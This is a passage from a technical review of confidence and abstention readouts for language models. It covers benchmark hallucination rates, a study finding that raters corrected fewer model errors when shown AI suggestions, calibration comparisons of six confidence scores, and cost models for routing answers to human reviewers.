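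Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it rarely abstains when it would be wrong. Excluding partly correct answers, about 76% of Fable's answers are right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's. Someone who reads a single answer and has no other readout therefore has more reason to trust it if it comes from Carbon.

The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of one point corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Fable would score higher than Carbon if the penalty were below about 0.54 points. Under the 19-point penalty of the refund program in the theory section, Carbon would score about −28 points on 100 questions and Fable about −350, while always abstaining would score 0. With this prompt, neither model abstains often enough for such a program, so the program's overseer would need another readout to filter the answers.

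The benchmark also can't separate a model's ability to identify questions it would get wrong from its tendency to guess. Carbon may have withheld some answers that would have been right, as the models in KARL's experiments did. To find out, an experimenter would have to make it answer every question. The hallucination rate is especially easy to lower, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. And most people who use a chatbot don't tell it that abstaining is better than guessing, so the models may abstain less in ordinary use.

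The top score has risen from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54. Claude 4.1 Opus scored the 4.8, the best of 36 models at the time, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high reasoning had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Dropping the easy questions lowered most models' scores, so the rise in the top score probably understates the improvement.

Because the models abstain in words, Jackson and colleagues needed a grading model with a page of instructions to recognize the abstentions. One example in the instructions is a reply that expresses ignorance and then names two people who might be the answer, which counts as not attempted.

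### People who see a model's suggestions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which showing people numerical confidence, such as "60% confident", often failed to correct their reliance on a model and sometimes made them rely on it too much. People did worst when the model was confidently wrong. Uncertainty expressed in words worked better, as did showing people the evidence without the model's verdict.

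In their own study, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, with short reasons but no confidences. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions. Raters saw Gemini's confidence in each part, could edit the answers it had filled in, and answered the parts it was unsure about. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

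| Condition | All items | Items the model got wrong: alone → assisted | Change on items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62.5% | | |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but assisted raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors, which an overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss. Displaying confidences didn't prevent this. The drop in corrections was almost as large when raters saw Gemini's confidences as when Sonnet's were hidden.

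The study can't isolate the effect of the displayed numbers, because the two kinds of help also differed in their models and formats. The records also don't show that raters were randomly assigned to conditions, so differences between the raters may explain part of the result.

Gemini's confidence was the share of its sampled answers that agreed, which can't flag an error that the model repeats every time. In one item, raters chose between two replies to a user's question about the harmful effects of music. All three unassisted raters chose the reply that the user had preferred. Gemini had filled in the other reply with 100% confidence, and all three assisted raters chose it. Nobody in the study saw the earlier conversation, so the assisted raters' choice may have been reasonable. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, which left the raters little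 to do but review its answers.

Raters' own doubts didn't always prevent mistakes either. In another item, a trading program told its manager about an insider tip, and the correct judgement was that its message was not deceptive. The three raters who worked alone got this right, with confidences of 75%, 75% and 50%. The three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were less confident on average, at 50%, 25% and 50%, but all got it wrong.

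### Six confidence scores before and after rescaling

A program that uses a model's confidence score depends entirely on the quality of that score, though it doesn't defer to the model the way a person might. Shi and colleagues compared six scores before and after Platt scaling. Four use only the model's text: stated confidence, agreement among five samples, the entropy of those samples, and a score they call computed confidence, which appears to be one minus the entropy. The other two are probes on the hidden states of the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B. One probe is linear, and the other is a small neural network with two hidden layers.

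| Score | ECE: raw | ECE: rescaled | Brier score: raw | Brier score: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

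Entropy's raw figures are probably so bad because entropy rises as confidence falls, which rescaling can correct by fitting a negative slope. Rescaling also reversed the order of the other scores, and the three with the lowest raw ECE, including both probes, had the three highest afterwards.

After rescaling, all six scores have Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.198, so they are about equally useful to a developer who has labelled answers to rescale them with. The linear probe has the lowest rescaled Brier score despite having the highest rescaled ECE, which means that it separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the rest. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one score over another, especially since Shi and colleagues warn that their trained methods used answers from different models to different questions. The raw figures matter more to someone who has no labels,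 and on those the probes and agreement do clearly better, although the probes have already used labels in training.

### Choosing which answers to check

Suppose a company uses a model to answer customer questions. A wrong answer that reaches a customer costs \$20, and having an employee check an answer costs \$4. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the employee always catches errors, checking saves money on average when $20(1-p) > 4$, or $p < 0.8$.

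The answers fall into four groups of 250. The readout is overconfident but ranks the groups correctly:

| Group | Reported confidence | Share right | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.96 | 10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 75 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.50 | 125 |

A program that applies the 0.8 threshold to the reported numbers checks no answers, and the 240 wrong answers cost \$4,800. If the company first rescales the numbers to match the shares of right answers, the program checks groups C and D. The checks cost \$2,000 and the 40 errors left in A and B cost \$800, which totals \$2,800.

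Now suppose the company instead has staff for exactly 250 checks a day. The program sends them the 250 answers with the lowest confidence, which are group D whether or not anyone has rescaled the numbers. The checks cost \$1,000 and the remaining 115 errors cost \$2,300. Calibration makes no difference here because the program uses only the ranking of the answers. If the readout always reported 0.76, the overall share of right answers, the program could only pick answers to check at random.

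| Readout | Daily cost with a threshold of 0.8 | Daily cost with 250 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, good ranking | \$4,800 | \$3,300 |
| The same, rescaled | \$2,800 | \$3,300 |
| Always 0.76 | \$4,000 | \$4,600 |

A company with a fixed team of reviewers can use uncertainty scores that rank answers well, even if the scores aren't calibrated. But it needs calibrated scores to work out how large the team should be.

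The rescaling also has to fit the questions the program handles. Shi and colleagues fitted rescaling maps on several pooled datasets, which lowered the ECE on the pooled test questions to between 0.04 and 0.09. Within single datasets, the ECE stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, and a program that handles only one kind of question would get this larger error.

The example optimistically assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If reviewers fix only a share $r$ of the errors they see and never make a right answer wrong, checking is worth the money only when $20r(1-p)$ is more than 4. In the rater study, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. With $r = 0.367$, the value of $p$ below which checking is worthwhile falls from 0.8 to about 0.46. Raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions were right on only 20.6% of those items. With $r = 0.206$, the threshold falls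 to about 0.03, so checking would almost never be worthwhile. Customer questions may be much easier to check than those items, but the best threshold still depends on the reviewer as well as the model.

Routing has worked poorly in practice, partly for this reason. In the same study, a perfect router, which picked the correct answer whenever either the unassisted raters or Sonnet had it, would have reached 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, rescaling method and human–model pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone.

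Some rules rarely used the raters. A fitted threshold on Gemini's agreement sent them only 54 of 3,163 questions, so they made 15 of the 418 corrections they could have made. On unsafe tasks for household robots, Sonnet's five samples agreed on the wrong answer in 39 cases that the raters got right. The rule kept Sonnet's answer in all 39 because it favoured the model in a tie.

A model's uncertainty also doesn't show that a person would do better. When Sonnet's sampled answers to questions about culture differed, the raters were right in 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right in 17 and the raters in 11. A system that routes questions to human reviewers therefore needs to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right as well as the model's.

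### Running costs

Most readouts take little compute. It takes more work to collect labelled answers and to keep the readout valid as the model and the questions change. The label counts in the table come from experiments in earlier sections, except for the 348 answers used to train a head in the rater study.

| Readout | Extra time per answer | Labelled data | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on request | A few tokens | Only to rescale it | New map for a new model or task |
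| Trained stated confidence | A few tokens, or about 150 with a written analysis | 2,000 questions for ConfTuner, 20,000 for RLCR | More training if the model changes |
| Abstention or confidence token | At most a few tokens | None for IDK-tuning; graded answers for Self-REF and CREDO | More training if the model changes |
| Token-probability score | None | Only to rescale it | New map; the provider may withdraw access |
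| Agreement | Several full answers, which can run in parallel | Only to rescale it | New map |
| Linear probe | Almost none | About 10,000 answers in Xi and colleagues | New map or new probe after a model update |
| Auxiliary head | About 5% more computing in Shelmanov and colleagues; a second pass for larger designs | From 348 answers to millions of claims | New labels and training after a model update |

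Developers can start using agreement between sampled answers without labels, but a trained head can take much less compute to run. One of the heads that Shi and colleagues trained on Qwen3.5-9B reads the question, the model's reasoning and the answer, and takes a fifth as much compute as drawing five samples. Its average AUROC within datasets was 0.728, against 0.698 for agreement, but the difference was within the margin of error. On two safety-related tests, the head's AUROC was 0.114 higher. In one of them, Qwen gave five identical answers to 62% of the items, so all of those items had the same agreement score.

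Without the written reasoning, the head's AUROC fell to 0.588. Developers who use a closed model may not get that reasoning. For example, Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return Claude's. Even a readout that needs no hidden states can stop working when a company changes what its API returns. Developers who depend on such a readout should keep a set of labelled questions to test a replacement.
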